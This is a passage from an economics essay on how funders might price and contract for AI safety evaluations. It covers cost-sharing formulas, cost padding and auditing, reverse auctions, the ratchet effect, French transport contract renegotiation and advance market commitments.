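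Two rules of thumb follow for a buyer facing two equally likely types of supplier. A fixed price is cheaper than full reimbursement only if the gap between the two types' costs is smaller than the saving an efficient supplier could make. The best single share of cost to reimburse is half that gap divided by that saving, capped at 1. In the original example, this is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. With a saving of 14, the best share is 1, but it would fall to about 0.7 if the buyer learned enough about the work to narrow the gap from 100 to 20, and to 0.25 if the gap narrowed to 7.

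Public buyers should lean further towards fixed prices than these rules suggest. A regulator may count the supplier's profit as a benefit and object to it only because raising taxes is costly. Gagnepain and Ivaldi put that cost at 0.40 per franc raised on average, so the weight w in the Laffont–Tirole formula is 0.40 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.29. With types spread evenly between 300 and 400 and savings of up to 100, the regulator's menu would run from a fixed price to a contract that reimburses 29% of cost, while the menu of a foundation concerned only with its own budget would run up to 100%.

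Gagnepain and Ivaldi also compared the actual French contracts with the optimal contracts under their model. Every version of the optimal contract did better than cost-plus. Fixed-price contracts did better than the optimal contract for an authority that knew little about its operator, but worse than the optimal contract for a fully informed one. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conjecture that fixed prices call for better-informed regulators. French authorities could learn from bus routes, fleets and years of operating history, but the paper reports that experts still criticised the authorities for assessing costs laxly.

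## When the reported cost is not the true cost

Reimbursing a share of the cost works as the formulas predict only if the observed cost is money the supplier spent on the buyer's work. The supplier can violate this condition through cost padding, which includes false billing and needless spending, such as on generous salaries or equipment it will keep. It can also do so through cost shifting, which means charging the reimbursing contract too much of a real cost that several contracts share.

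*Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) collects cases from American defence contracting. In 1985 a federal grand jury indicted General Electric over alleged false billing. The company was accused of exaggerating employees' time cards on nuclear warhead work, at a cost to the government of at least $800,000. In 1989 the government recovered $200 million from Sundstrand for cost shifting, after a court found that the company had mixed commercial costs with government ones. Needless spending is harder to take to court, because the supplier did spend the money and can usually argue that the spending was useful.

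### When it pays to inflate the accounts

Suppose the supplier spends an extra dollar on something the work does not require. It bears only 1 − b of that dollar, so if the spending is worth v to it, padding pays when

v > 1 − b

Suppose the staff value a conference trip at 40 cents per dollar spent. At b = 0.5, each dollar spent costs the supplier 50 cents, so the trip is not worth taking. At b = 0.7, it costs the supplier only 30 cents, so the staff will want to go.

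For an AI evaluator, v may be quite high, because much of what one contract does not need, such as a general-purpose test suite or an extra researcher, will help with later clients and papers. A nonprofit may sincerely think this is money well spent, but the buyer has still paid for something it did not order.

A dollar that the supplier bills but never spends costs it nothing, so it collects the whole of b. Let q be the chance of being caught and k the penalty for each false dollar, including repayment. False billing pays when

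b > q × k

With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of three dollars per false dollar, q × k is 0.3, so reimbursing any larger share of reported costs makes false billing profitable. Full reimbursement would need a penalty of at least ten dollars per false dollar, and limited liability can make a penalty that large impossible. If the most a supplier can lose is a contract payment of 350 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and it bills 70 falsely, the penalty is at most five dollars per false dollar, which deters false billing only up to b = 0.5. Honesty and fear for its reputation add to the supplier's penalty, perhaps by a great deal in a field where a few funders all know each other.

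A supplier can profit by shifting costs whenever two of its contracts reimburse at different rates. Moving a dollar of cost from a contract with share b₂ to one with share b₁ earns the supplier b₁ − b₂. Suppose a tester who costs 120 a year divides her time equally between a foundation that reimburses 80% of cost and a developer that pays a fixed price. If the supplier records 100 against the foundation's contract and 20 against the developer's, instead of 60 against each, the foundation pays 0.8 × 40 = 32 more. An auditor who checks only the total on the time sheets will find nothing wrong, because the total is still correct.

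Under a fixed price, none of this earns the supplier anything on the contract itself, though a supplier that expects to sell again may still want its costs to look high.

### How padding changes the best share

In the running example, the supplier's cost before economising was either 300 or 400, and with honest accounts the best single share was 0.5. Now suppose each supplier can also spend on things the work does not need. The first such dollar is worth 80 cents to the supplier, and the value falls by one cent with each further thousand dollars. The supplier pads until that value drops to 1 − b, so padding is 100 × (b − 0.2), or zero if b is below 0.2. The buyer again sets F so that a high-cost supplier just breaks even, this time counting the supplier's gain from padding.

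| Reimbursed share (b) | Padding | Expected payment, honest accounts | Expected payment with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 340.6 | 341.8 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 337.5 | 348 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 340.6 | 366.8 |
| 1 | 80 | 350 | 398 |

The best share falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Raising b now increases waste as well as weakening effort, and the waste grows faster than b does. The buyer may have to set the share lower still, because deterring false billing requires keeping b below q × k.

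Padding raises the buyer's costs more when the supplier can choose between a fixed price of 250 and full reimbursement. With honest accounts, the buyer paid 325 on average. Now a high-cost supplier on full reimbursement runs up 80 of needless spending and collects 480. A low-cost supplier could do the same and get a benefit worth 32, so the buyer has to raise the fixed price to 282 to keep it from choosing reimbursement. The average payment rises to 381, which is more than a single fixed price of 350. Even a buyer who knew exactly what the padding was worth to the supplier, and deducted that amount from the reimbursement, would pay 349 on average.

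*Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion* (Laffont and Tirole, 1992) finds that the contract must have a fixed price if nobody audits for padding. The condition v > 1 − b implies the same when a padded dollar is worth a full dollar to the supplier (v = 1), because any positive b then makes padding worthwhile.

Bougheas and Worrall assume instead that each dollar of padding is worth less than a dollar to the firm, and less than the one before it. Their regulator sees total cost but cannot separate the padding from the rest. The best contract in their model tolerates some padding because eliminating it would leave larger rents to low-cost firms. High-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones. They conclude, perhaps uncomfortably for a buyer of evaluations, that if the parties designed a contract with some padding in mind, finding padding later is not in itself evidence of a breach.

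### How large padding is

The direct estimates are old and come from other industries. Bougheas and Worrall cite a 1984 audit by the US defence department's inspector-general, which found inflated charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases, though the overpricing came to only 6% of the equipment's value. They also cite studies from 1968 and 1970 that estimated padding at 20 to 25% in the divisions of three large American corporations. Some famous examples are weaker evidence than they look. The Pentagon paid $436 for a hammer that sold for $7 in shops, but much of the difference was overhead that its own accounting rules required the contractor to add.

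A more recent experiment tested computer repair, a market in which customers cannot judge the work. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. The extra could come from needless repairs or from charges for work the shop did not do. *The effect of priming on fraud* explains that the literature on such markets calls these overtreatment and overcharging. An insured customer resembles a buyer with b = 1 who barely checks the bill.

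Recent defence audits give a far lower figure. Redstone GCI's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Incurred Cost Audit Findings*, a consultancy's account of the 2024 results, reports that auditors questioned $760 million, well under 1% of the dollars they examined, and that contracting officers were likely to uphold about 31% of that. These contractors keep their books expecting an audit, and auditors cannot question what they miss, so the figure is closer to a lower bound for suppliers under heavy scrutiny.

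None of these numbers comes from AI evaluation, and they vary too widely to apply any one of them there. Still, if the French bus estimate applied, an evaluator would save 14 by economising, which is less than the 21 added by padding a cost of 350 by 6%.

### What it costs to run an evaluation

The best public data on evaluation costs covers model usage. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average run cost less than two dollars, but costs varied widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found in the leaderboard's cost records that one pass through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, a 400-fold difference that Ndzomga attributes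 to model prices and to the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work in steps.

The gap remains with newer models. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs from June 2026 for three frontier models running in the same scaffold. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model. Running GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost between $122 and $1,305.

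The article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks in one comparison of agent configurations. It also describes a web-browsing benchmark on which one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate machine-learning papers, is among the most expensive tests the article lists, at about $9,500 for one full evaluation.

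*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the nearest figures for the cost of testing dangerous capabilities. One attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI generally ran ten attempts per model, so testing one model on one such exercise would cost at most about $850.

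These sums exclude staff costs and are small beside the $300,000 or $400,000 in the running example, but they can grow quickly. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times, for more reliable results, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

A supplier with a high b can therefore inflate its bill by running more samples, and it can justify each one because more compute can reveal more capability. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with an 80% chance of success. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. A supplier that uses twenty times as many tokens as the others may be padding its costs or may be the only one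 that tested the model properly.

The buyer can reduce the ambiguity by fixing the number of attempts and the token limit before work starts. But a limit set too low would hide capabilities, so a stopping rule may be better. AISI is trying to define the smallest informative budget by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows. A contract could reimburse further runs until a larger budget no longer helps the model solve harder tasks.

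### Which costs the buyer can check

A supplier's largest costs are often the hardest to check. Payroll records show what a researcher earns, but only her own time sheet shows how she divided the week. One team can also have many funders. METR, for example, lists individuals, foundations, pooled funds and a government institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so it cannot overcharge a developer for them. But an evaluator that had the same mix of funders and sold assessments would have to decide every month which funder or customer to charge for which hours.

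The same problem is worse with test tools. Suppose a supplier spends 90 on a test suite and uses it for three clients. It could charge each client 30, or charge all 90 to the first client, who needed it built. Both are defensible. Charging each client 90 is false billing, but no client could detect it from its own invoice alone.

Donated inputs can mislead a buyer even when nobody cheats. METR uses access and tokens that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI provide for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a supplier gets tokens worth 20 for free, its observed cost is 20 lower than that of a rival who does the same work but has to pay for them. A buyer who treats the lower figure as the true cost will set the next price too low for the rival. However, a supplier that bills donated tokens at list price is charging for an expense it never had.

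Human baselines, in which experts attempt the same tasks as the model, can be expensive. METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $57,000. Payments to outside experts leave a bank record, but hours worked by the supplier's own staff do not. The supplier can also reuse the baseline for later clients.

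| Cost | Outside evidence | What rests on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Payroll records | The split of hours between funders |
| Test tools | Invoices for purchased software | The share each client should bear |
| Model usage | The provider's invoice and run logs | The need for the extra runs |
| Donated compute and access | The developer's record of credits | The part used on this contract |
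| Human baselines | Payments to outside experts | Hours worked by its own staff, reuse of old results |

Even an outside invoice may be wrong. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a model provider can inflate the bill for reasoning that the customer cannot see. The provider can report more tokens than the model produced, or make the model produce text that adds nothing to the answer. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model needed only about 70 queries to catch a provider that misreported its token counts. That test does not address needless text.

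A usage bill depends on the mix of input and output tokens as well as the total. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for one 100-million-token attempt with Claude Mythos Preview. This is a ceiling on the cost, because the estimate priced every token at the output rate of $125 per million, although input tokens cost $25 per million. A buyer who wants to check the bill needs logs that count input and output tokens separately.

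### What the buyer can do about it

Allowable-cost rules list what the buyer will reimburse and how the supplier must divide shared costs. A rule can exclude travel, or require the supplier to spread the cost of a test suite over all the contracts that use it. These rules work well for costs that are easy to name, but much less well against an unnecessary amount of something allowed, such as a sixth week of testing. If all funders required the same allocation method and compared records, they would catch a supplier that charged the same hour twice, but not one that moved an hour from one funder to another.

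Formal rules also need an accounting system to support them. The US government applies its Cost Accounting Standards only to large contracts, and the threshold is rising from $7.5 million to $35 million (Reynolds, *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*). A $350,000 evaluation costs one-hundredth of the new threshold.

Auditing the accounts raises q, the chance of detection. According to GAO, which investigates spending for the US Congress, the Defense Contract Audit Agency checks contractors' costs before certain contracts can close and uses risk-based sampling to limit the number of audits. Redstone GCI reports that the agency audits about 500 of the 3,500 cost proposals it receives each year, and that those 500 contain about three-quarters of the dollars. The average proposal therefore has a one in seven chance of being audited, and a small contract's chance is presumably lower. At one in seven,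 with full reimbursement, the penalty would have to be seven times the false charge, even if auditors never missed anything.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) counted $5.3 billion in savings from $788.4 billion of contract costs examined in fiscal 2025. Reynolds reports a return of $16.20 for each dollar spent on forward pricing audits, which examine a supplier's estimates before the parties agree on a price, but only $1.80 for audits of costs already incurred. When auditors questioned incurred costs, their challenges were upheld for 42.6% of the amount questioned, up from 31.4% a year earlier. A buyer with a small audit budget should probably spend it on checking the supplier's estimates before signing.

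The running example gives an upper limit for that budget. A buyer who responds to padding by lowering the share b from 0.5 to 0.25 pays 341.8. With a perfect audit, the buyer could return to a share of 0.5 and pay 337.5, saving about 4, or offer the choice between 250 and reimbursement and save about 17. If the audit costs more than it saves, the buyer should accept a little padding.

Real audits are imperfect. Laffont and Tirole find that the buyer should reimburse less under imperfect auditing than under perfect auditing, but more than with no auditing. If the supplier might bribe or befriend the auditor, the effect on reimbursement is ambiguous. A low b leaves less padding to hide, but it also gives the supplier larger rents, and so more money to spend on suppressing evidence.

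Standard hourly rates stop a supplier from gaining by inflating salaries, because the buyer pays an agreed sum per hour whatever the employee earns. But they give the supplier more reason to inflate hours. If the rate is $150 and a junior tester costs $60 an hour, every extra hour earns the supplier $90, whether or not the work needs it. The buyer can set separate rates for senior and junior staff and cap the hours, but it still has to trust the time sheets.

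A ceiling on reimbursement limits how much a supplier can pad its costs, but the supplier still has the same reason to pad them up to the ceiling. If its true cost is 260 and the ceiling is 350, it can add 90. A supplier whose costs exceed the ceiling has a reason to move some of them to another funder's contract or, if its costs are honestly high, to refuse the job.

The buyer can avoid the supplier's books altogether by tying the price to outside input prices. For a contract worth 350 at signing, of which 320 is for staff and 30 for model usage, the rule might be

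P = 320 × (wage index now ÷ wage index at signing) + 30 × (token price now ÷ token price at signing)

If wages rise by 5% and token prices halve, the payment is 336 + 15 = 351. The supplier cannot raise the payment by spending or billing more, and it keeps any savings, as under a fixed price. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for scientific agents, measures cost in a related way, applying a frozen list of prices to logged model usage so that a change in a provider's prices does not distort the comparison. A contract that reimbursed logged usage at listed prices would remove disputes about the rate paid, though the supplier could still run too many samples.

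Indexing protects the supplier only against changes in prices. If the model behaves oddly and the testers need twice the planned hours, the supplier bears all of the extra cost. A low-cost supplier also keeps the same information rent as under a fixed price. Neither party must be able to control the index. A developer that buys an evaluation of its own model sets that model's token price, so the contract should use the average token price across several providers. A general wage index may poorly track the pay of people who can test frontier models.

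## Finding the price through bidding and repeated purchases

An index can update a price, but the contract still needs a starting price. If several suppliers can do the work, the buyer can get one by inviting bids. McAfee and McMillan note in *Government procurement and international trade* that a government that knew each firm's expected cost would not need a tender, because it could order from the cheapest firm. Through a tender, the buyer learns something about costs without inspecting anyone's accounts.

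### Reverse auctions

In a reverse auction, suppliers bid to do a job and the lowest bid wins. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the buyer sets a reserve price, which is the most it will pay, and the winner receives the second-lowest bid, or the reserve price if nobody else bids below it. A supplier does best to bid its full cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Bidding higher could only lose it profitable jobs, and bidding lower could only win it jobs that make a loss.

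In the running example, a supplier's full cost, including the burden of effort, is 250 or 350 (in thousands of dollars) with equal probability. Suppose the reserve price is 350 and one supplier's cost says nothing about another's. The price drops to 250 only when at least two bidders have low costs. With two bidders this happens one time in four, so the expected price is

0.25 × 250 + 0.75 × 350 = 325

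| Bidders | Chance that at least two have low costs | Expected price | Winner's average full cost | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 325 | 275 | 50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 300 | 262.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 11/16 | 281.3 | 256.3 | 25 |

Offering a lone supplier with honest accounts the choice between a fixed price of 250 and reimbursement also cost 325 on average, so a second bidder is worth as much to the buyer as offering that choice. Three bidders bring the price below even the 312.5 of the exact-cost scheme. Because the price is fixed, the buyer also doesn't have to worry about padded costs.

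The second bidder saves the buyer 25 only by improving the odds of finding a low-cost supplier. The winner's profit still averages 50, as it did with one bidder, and starts to fall only with the third. A second bidder can reduce that profit if suppliers' costs are correlated, as they might be for evaluators that hire from the same small pool and test the same models. If two suppliers always had the same cost, they would bid the price down to that cost. The price would then average 300, and neither would make a profit.

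Kang and Miller's *Winning by Default* found that in government procurement, soliciting, identifying and processing one more bid costs a lot relative to the savings from competition. In the example, the second and third bidders each save the buyer 25 and the fourth saves about 19, so a tender that costs 30 per extra bid is not worth running. Suppliers also spend time on proposals, and a high-cost supplier makes no profit in this auction even when it wins, so it may not bid if it knows its cost. If every supplier has high costs, the buyer may then receive no bids. The buyer can reduce this risk by paying for proposals.

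The result also depends on both sides keeping to the rules. If two bidders agree that one of them will always bid 350, the price goes back to 350. The buyer may be tempted to cheat too. *Sequential Procurement Auctions* (Luton and McAfee, 1986) points out that a buyer can usually work out the winner's cost from a sealed bid and could then offer to pay only that amount. Suppliers who expect this will bid higher.

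### Bidding for a share of the cost

A buyer that trusts the accounts can combine an auction with cost sharing. It announces the share of costs it will reimburse, b, and suppliers bid the fixed sum, F, they want on top. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, derived the best contract of this kind for a buyer facing several bidders, who may dislike risk. The share has to balance the winner's incentive to limit costs, the strength of the competition and the division of risk. They found that the best contract is never cost-plus and may be a fixed price, but usually lies between the two.

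Cost sharing strengthens competition because it narrows the cost gap between suppliers. With b at 0.5, a low-cost supplier in the example needs an F of at least 137.5 and a high-cost supplier needs at least 187.5. This gap is 50, compared with 100 under a fixed price, so a low-cost winner facing a high-cost rival makes half as much profit. The buyer loses 12.5 because the winner tries less hard to cut costs.

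| Bidders | Expected payment, fixed price | Best reimbursed share | Expected payment at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 0.5 | 337.5 |
| 2 | 325 | 0.5 | 312.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.375 | 293 |
| 4 | 281.3 | 0.25 | 278.1 |

Under a cost-plus contract (b = 1), every supplier would accept an F of zero, so the buyer couldn't tell from the bids which supplier was cheapest. The buyer would have to pick one at random and would pay 350 on average, however many bid.

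With four bidders, cost sharing saves only about 3, which would hardly pay for an audit of the winner's accounts. Buyers in established markets often don't use it. *Incentive Contract Use in Military Construction* (Chun, 1992) reports that the US Air Force used firm fixed-price contracts for over 99% of its military construction awards, and uses the McAfee–McMillan model to examine whether incentive contracts would have cost less.

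The share can also depend on the bids. In the model in Laffont and Tirole's *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (1987), a winner that announces a lower expected cost bears a larger share of any overrun and receives a larger fixed payment. The fixed payment also rises with the second-lowest announced cost. This combines an auction with the menus described earlier.

In a crude version for the running example, the buyer asks two suppliers whether either will do the work for 250, and reimburses one of them in full if both refuse. A low-cost supplier gains nothing by refusing, so a dollar more than 250 is enough to persuade it. Three times in four, at least one of the two has low costs, so the expected payment is 0.75 × 250 + 0.25 × 400 = 287.5. That is the lowest figure so far for two suppliers, but it relies on honest accounts and on the buyer never responding to two refusals by offering 350.

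### Offers that rise until someone accepts

A foundation that doesn't know what an evaluation costs could post an offer of 250, raise it by 10 every month until a supplier takes the job, and pay on delivery. It would not need sealed bids or accounts, and it would learn something about the cost from the price the supplier accepted.

The information is worse than it looks, because a supplier waits for an offer above its cost. If a low-cost supplier with one rival waits until the offer has almost reached 350, it still gets the job when the rival has high costs, which is half the time, and earns a profit of about 100. Waiting is therefore worth about 50, so the supplier will refuse anything below 300. With two rivals, waiting is worth only 25, so the lowest acceptable offer is 275. If the steps are small, the buyer pays the same on average as in the reverse auction, 325 with two suppliers and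 300 with three.

A supplier with no rivals waits for the last offer unless it thinks the buyer might give up first. If it sees a 10% chance each month that the offer will disappear, waiting another month gives it a 90% chance of gaining another 10 and a 10% chance of losing its whole profit. It accepts once the profit reaches 90, when the offer is 340. If the monthly chance were 20%, it would accept at 290. If the supplier doesn't know where the offers will stop, it may hold out for more than 350.

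Waiting hurts the buyer too. Raising the offer from 250 to 350 in monthly steps of 10 takes ten months, and a developer may release the model before anyone has tested it. Raising the offer faster would give a lone supplier even more reason to wait for the next increase.

The buyer also has to decide whether a supplier can reserve the job. If the money goes to whoever delivers first, two evaluators may each spend 200 or more on the same work and one will get nothing. Small nonprofits could not take that risk often. A better rule would let the first supplier to accept hold the price for a fixed period, and would reopen the offer if that supplier fails to deliver.

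### When the next price follows the last cost

A buyer with a single supplier can try to learn from repeated purchases instead. It pays a cautious price the first time, then bases the next price on what the work cost. Suppose the first price is 350 and the second is the first-round cost plus 50, to cover the burden of efficient effort. A low-cost supplier can economise in both rounds or only in the second.

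| | Economises in both rounds | Economises only in the second |
|---|---|---|
| First-round observed cost | 200 | 300 |
| First-round profit after effort | 100 | 50 |
| Second price | 250 | 350 |
| Second-round profit after effort | 0 | 100 |
| Total profit | 100 | 150 |

Every dollar the supplier saves in the first round lowers the second price by a dollar, so the supplier gains nothing from the saving and still bears the effort of making it. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a buyer tightens the terms for a supplier that has shown it can work cheaply, so suppliers avoid showing that they can. Here the buyer pays 700 over the two rounds, the same as if it had offered 350 twice, and the supplier wastes money it could have saved.

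The rule is even worse with a high-cost supplier. If the supplier makes no effort in the first round, it spends 400 and loses 50, but the second price is then 450, which gives it a profit of 100. The buyer can prevent this by capping the second price at 350.

A price based on the previous round's cost is a form of delayed cost reimbursement, so it involves the same trade-off already described for b. If the second price falls by only half of what the supplier saves in the first round, a low-cost supplier makes half the efficient effort in the first round, and the second price is 325. With a cap of 350, the buyer pays a total of 687.5 over the two rounds, averaged across both types of supplier. It would pay 650 if it offered the choice between 250 and reimbursement in each round and kept to that offer.

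The usual remedy for the ratchet effect is for the buyer to commit to the prices for all rounds before the first one. The price can fall over time, for instance from 350 to 330, as long as it doesn't depend on what the supplier spends. A buyer with several suppliers could also base each one's next price on what the others spent, so that no supplier could raise its own price by wasting money. This works only if the suppliers all do much the same job.

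Commitment is difficult because, as explained earlier, the buyer wants to switch a supplier to a fixed price of 350 once the supplier has chosen reimbursement. With two rounds, a low-cost supplier that expects the switch can choose reimbursement, make no profit in the first round and earn 100 in the second. To discourage this, the buyer could offer a fixed price of 300 in each round to any supplier that accepts it from the start. A low-cost supplier earns 100 in total either way, so a dollar more would persuade it to accept. The buyer pays an average of 675 over two rounds, which is 25 more than if it could commit.

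A buyer with several possible suppliers can also use the second tender to put pressure on the first winner. In Luton and McAfee's model, several firms bid for two similar projects in a row and may find a cheaper method before the second. The buyer does best by committing to a handicap against the first winner, which must beat its own first-round cost, while a rival need only beat the price the winner effectively received in that round. The buyer will sometimes choose a more expensive supplier, but the threat of the handicap makes low-cost firms bid more aggressively. Luton and McAfee mention that the electric utility Ontario Hydro required an incumbent to lower its cost by 15% to keep the work. If a buyer of evaluations cut a price of 350 by 15%, to 297.5, a low-cost supplier would stay but a high-cost supplier would leave, which is a poor result if nobody can replace it.

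### Renegotiation in French city transport

*The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2012) estimates what the lack of commitment costs, using 136 contracts with private operators in 49 of the French transport networks described earlier, from 1987 to 2001. A 1993 law required cities to put the service out to tender every five years. Most authorities instead used the deadline to renegotiate with the existing operator. In more than 60% of cases only one firm bid, and only two new operators appeared over the whole period.

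Twenty contracts changed form on renewal, 17 of them from cost-plus to a fixed price. The operators that made this switch received fixed payments 40.9% higher than operators that had always been on fixed prices, after allowing for the size of the fleet and network, the politics of the authority and differences between firms. So operators that began on full reimbursement later got a better fixed price, as in the numerical example, where the supplier that waited got 350 and the other got 300. Gagnepain and colleagues considered whether the higher payments came from operators gaining bargaining power over time, but found no upward trend in payments to support this.

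They then built a model in which the authority offers a choice of contracts, learns from the operator's decision and cannot commit not to improve its later offer. Using their estimated parameters, they simulated what would have happened if authorities could have committed for the whole period. The simulation covers only networks with right-wing authorities, because it requires authorities to give positive weight to operators' profits and left-wing ones appeared to give them none.

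| Average network, millions of euros | With renegotiation | With full commitment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the operator | 27.5 | 33.6 | +6.1 |
| Cost to taxpayers, including the cost of raising taxes | 35.7 | 43.7 | +8.0 |
| Operator's profit | 71.3 | 79.5 | +8.2 |
| Total welfare | 50.9 | 53.0 | +2.1 |

Commitment raises total welfare, but the operators receive the gain and taxpayers pay more. Gagnepain and colleagues suggest that this is why operators lobbied for longer contracts. The size of the welfare gain depends heavily on the weight given to profit. In the model, a euro of operator profit counts as about 1.2 euros, the weight estimated for right-wing authorities. If profit counted one for one, the operators' gain of 8.2 million would barely exceed the extra 8.0 million that taxpayers pay.

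If a foundation buying evaluations cares only about its own budget, the ability to commit cannot raise its expected payment, because it could always commit to the terms that renegotiation would have produced. The French authorities in the simulation pay more when they can commit because they value the operators' profits almost as highly as the public money spent on them, so they use commitment to move more operators onto generous fixed prices.

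The estimates are also limited because Gagnepain and colleagues assume that an operator's underlying cost never changes. They leave out any reputation an authority might build for refusing to improve its offers, so they describe their analysis as a worst case. They also did not find the falling payments that the ratchet effect would produce. Their study is about buyers who reward suppliers for holding out, and it offers little evidence about buyers who penalize suppliers for having low costs.

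### Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, funders promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier, provided the product meets a published specification. This addresses a problem with repeated bargaining. Once a supplier has built a factory or a test suite, it has little power to refuse a low price, and a supplier that expects this may not build at all.

Funders launched the first such commitment in 2009 for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion, and the price was $7 a dose. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, spent a further $3.3 billion. Christopher Snyder, an economist who worked on the design with Michael Kremer and Jonathan Levin, discusses it in Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*.

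Snyder says the funders were very uncertain about the cost of production and capacity, while the manufacturers knew more and had a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The funders could compare similar vaccines and talk to former industry officials, but in the end they had to settle on a cost estimate in advance. He argues for choosing a high one when the vaccine's social value is large, because paying a dollar too much per dose does far less harm than getting no vaccine.

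Frontier, a fund led by the payments company Stripe that buys permanent carbon removal, instead pays each supplier its own price, according to Snyder. He gives the example of three producers that remove carbon for $1,000, $500 and $350 a ton. This approach helps young technologies become cheaper, but a supplier that expects to receive its own price has a reason to quote a high one. As an alternative, Snyder suggests promising to buy a much larger quantity at $50 a ton ten years from now.

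| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | Size of the fund, price per dose, product specification | Total commitment, permanence of the removal |
| Left open | Which firms supply, how much and how soon | Which firms supply, and the price per ton |
| How suppliers' costs entered | The funders' estimate when they set the price | The price each supplier asks |

The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, reports that vaccines supported by the commitment had reached more than 150 million children by 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the design. Snyder thinks manufacturers would probably have developed the pneumococcal vaccine anyway for rich countries, so the commitment mainly affected how fast it reached poor ones. He, Kremer and Levin compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, on which Gavi spent a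 similar amount without an advance market commitment, and found that the pneumococcal vaccine spread about five years faster. Snyder notes that this compares only two cases. He and the CGD article's author both help run the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that promotes such commitments.

Even when the price is right, a lone supplier may deliver too slowly. In the vaccine case, only two firms had suitable vaccines in late trials, and one was not designing its production for a low-cost market, so the designers had one viable supplier. They worried that it would save money by building half the capacity and delivering in 20 years what the funders wanted in ten. Similarly, if a fund promises 350 for each of 40 evaluations, an evaluator could save money by using one team instead of two and still collect the same total, only more slowly. The fund would therefore need a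 delivery schedule as well as a price, perhaps with a lower price for late work.

Statecraft also reports a suggestion from Snyder that could help buyers who have only one supplier for each product. Funders could hold a competition between diseases before deciding which vaccine to pay for, so that a manufacturer that exaggerates its costs risks losing the whole commitment to a different disease. Similarly, a foundation could ask for prices on tests of AI models' cyber-attack skills, deception, and help with biological weapons, and fund the test that offered the most for the money. But it would have to decide how much each test was worth, and might leave the most important risk untested.

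A promise to pay years later is worth little unless suppliers believe it. For the pneumococcal commitment, the World Bank held the donors' money in trust. Only a handful of similar commitments have followed in 17 years. CGD attributes this to their size, the time they take to design and the shortage of institutions that can run them. A promise to buy a few evaluations would be much smaller, and the buyer could place the money with a third party that pays once the evaluations are accepted.

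### Whether safety work meets the conditions

The most obvious difficulty is that there are few suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six outside evaluators, but those six don't all do the same work. A buyer that wants a particular dangerous-capability evaluation may find only one or two suppliers who can do it well. If there is only one bidder, the buyer pays the reserve price, so it still has to guess the cost. With two bidders, the example suggests a saving of 25 on a price of 350, and a complicated tender could easily cost that much to run.

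Bidding and repeated purchases are more likely to reveal a price for audits. From 2028 the Illinois law will require several developers to buy an audit every year, and it lists what each report must contain. Firms that already check companies' internal controls could enter this market more easily than they could learn to test a model for bioweapons knowledge. If four or five did, a developer could estimate the cost well from their bids, although the lowest bidder may also plan to do the least work.

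Bids are comparable only if they are for the same job. If one evaluator bids 280 and another 340, their costs may differ, or the first may plan three attempts at each task and the second ten. When the evaluator only re-runs the developer's own tests, the buyer can make bids comparable by fixing the number of attempts and the token budget. When the evaluator chooses the methods, the buyer has to compare proposals as well as prices, and can infer little about cost from the lowest bid.

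Suppliers may not know the cost of a new kind of evaluation either. Suppose the job would cost each of three evaluators 350, but they estimate 300, 340 and 390 and bid accordingly. The one that estimated 300 wins, is paid the second-lowest bid, 340, and loses 10. Bidders who expect this will add a margin, and others may ask for more money halfway through. A paid pilot, with the results open to all bidders, would reduce the guesswork before the buyer fixed a price for the full job.

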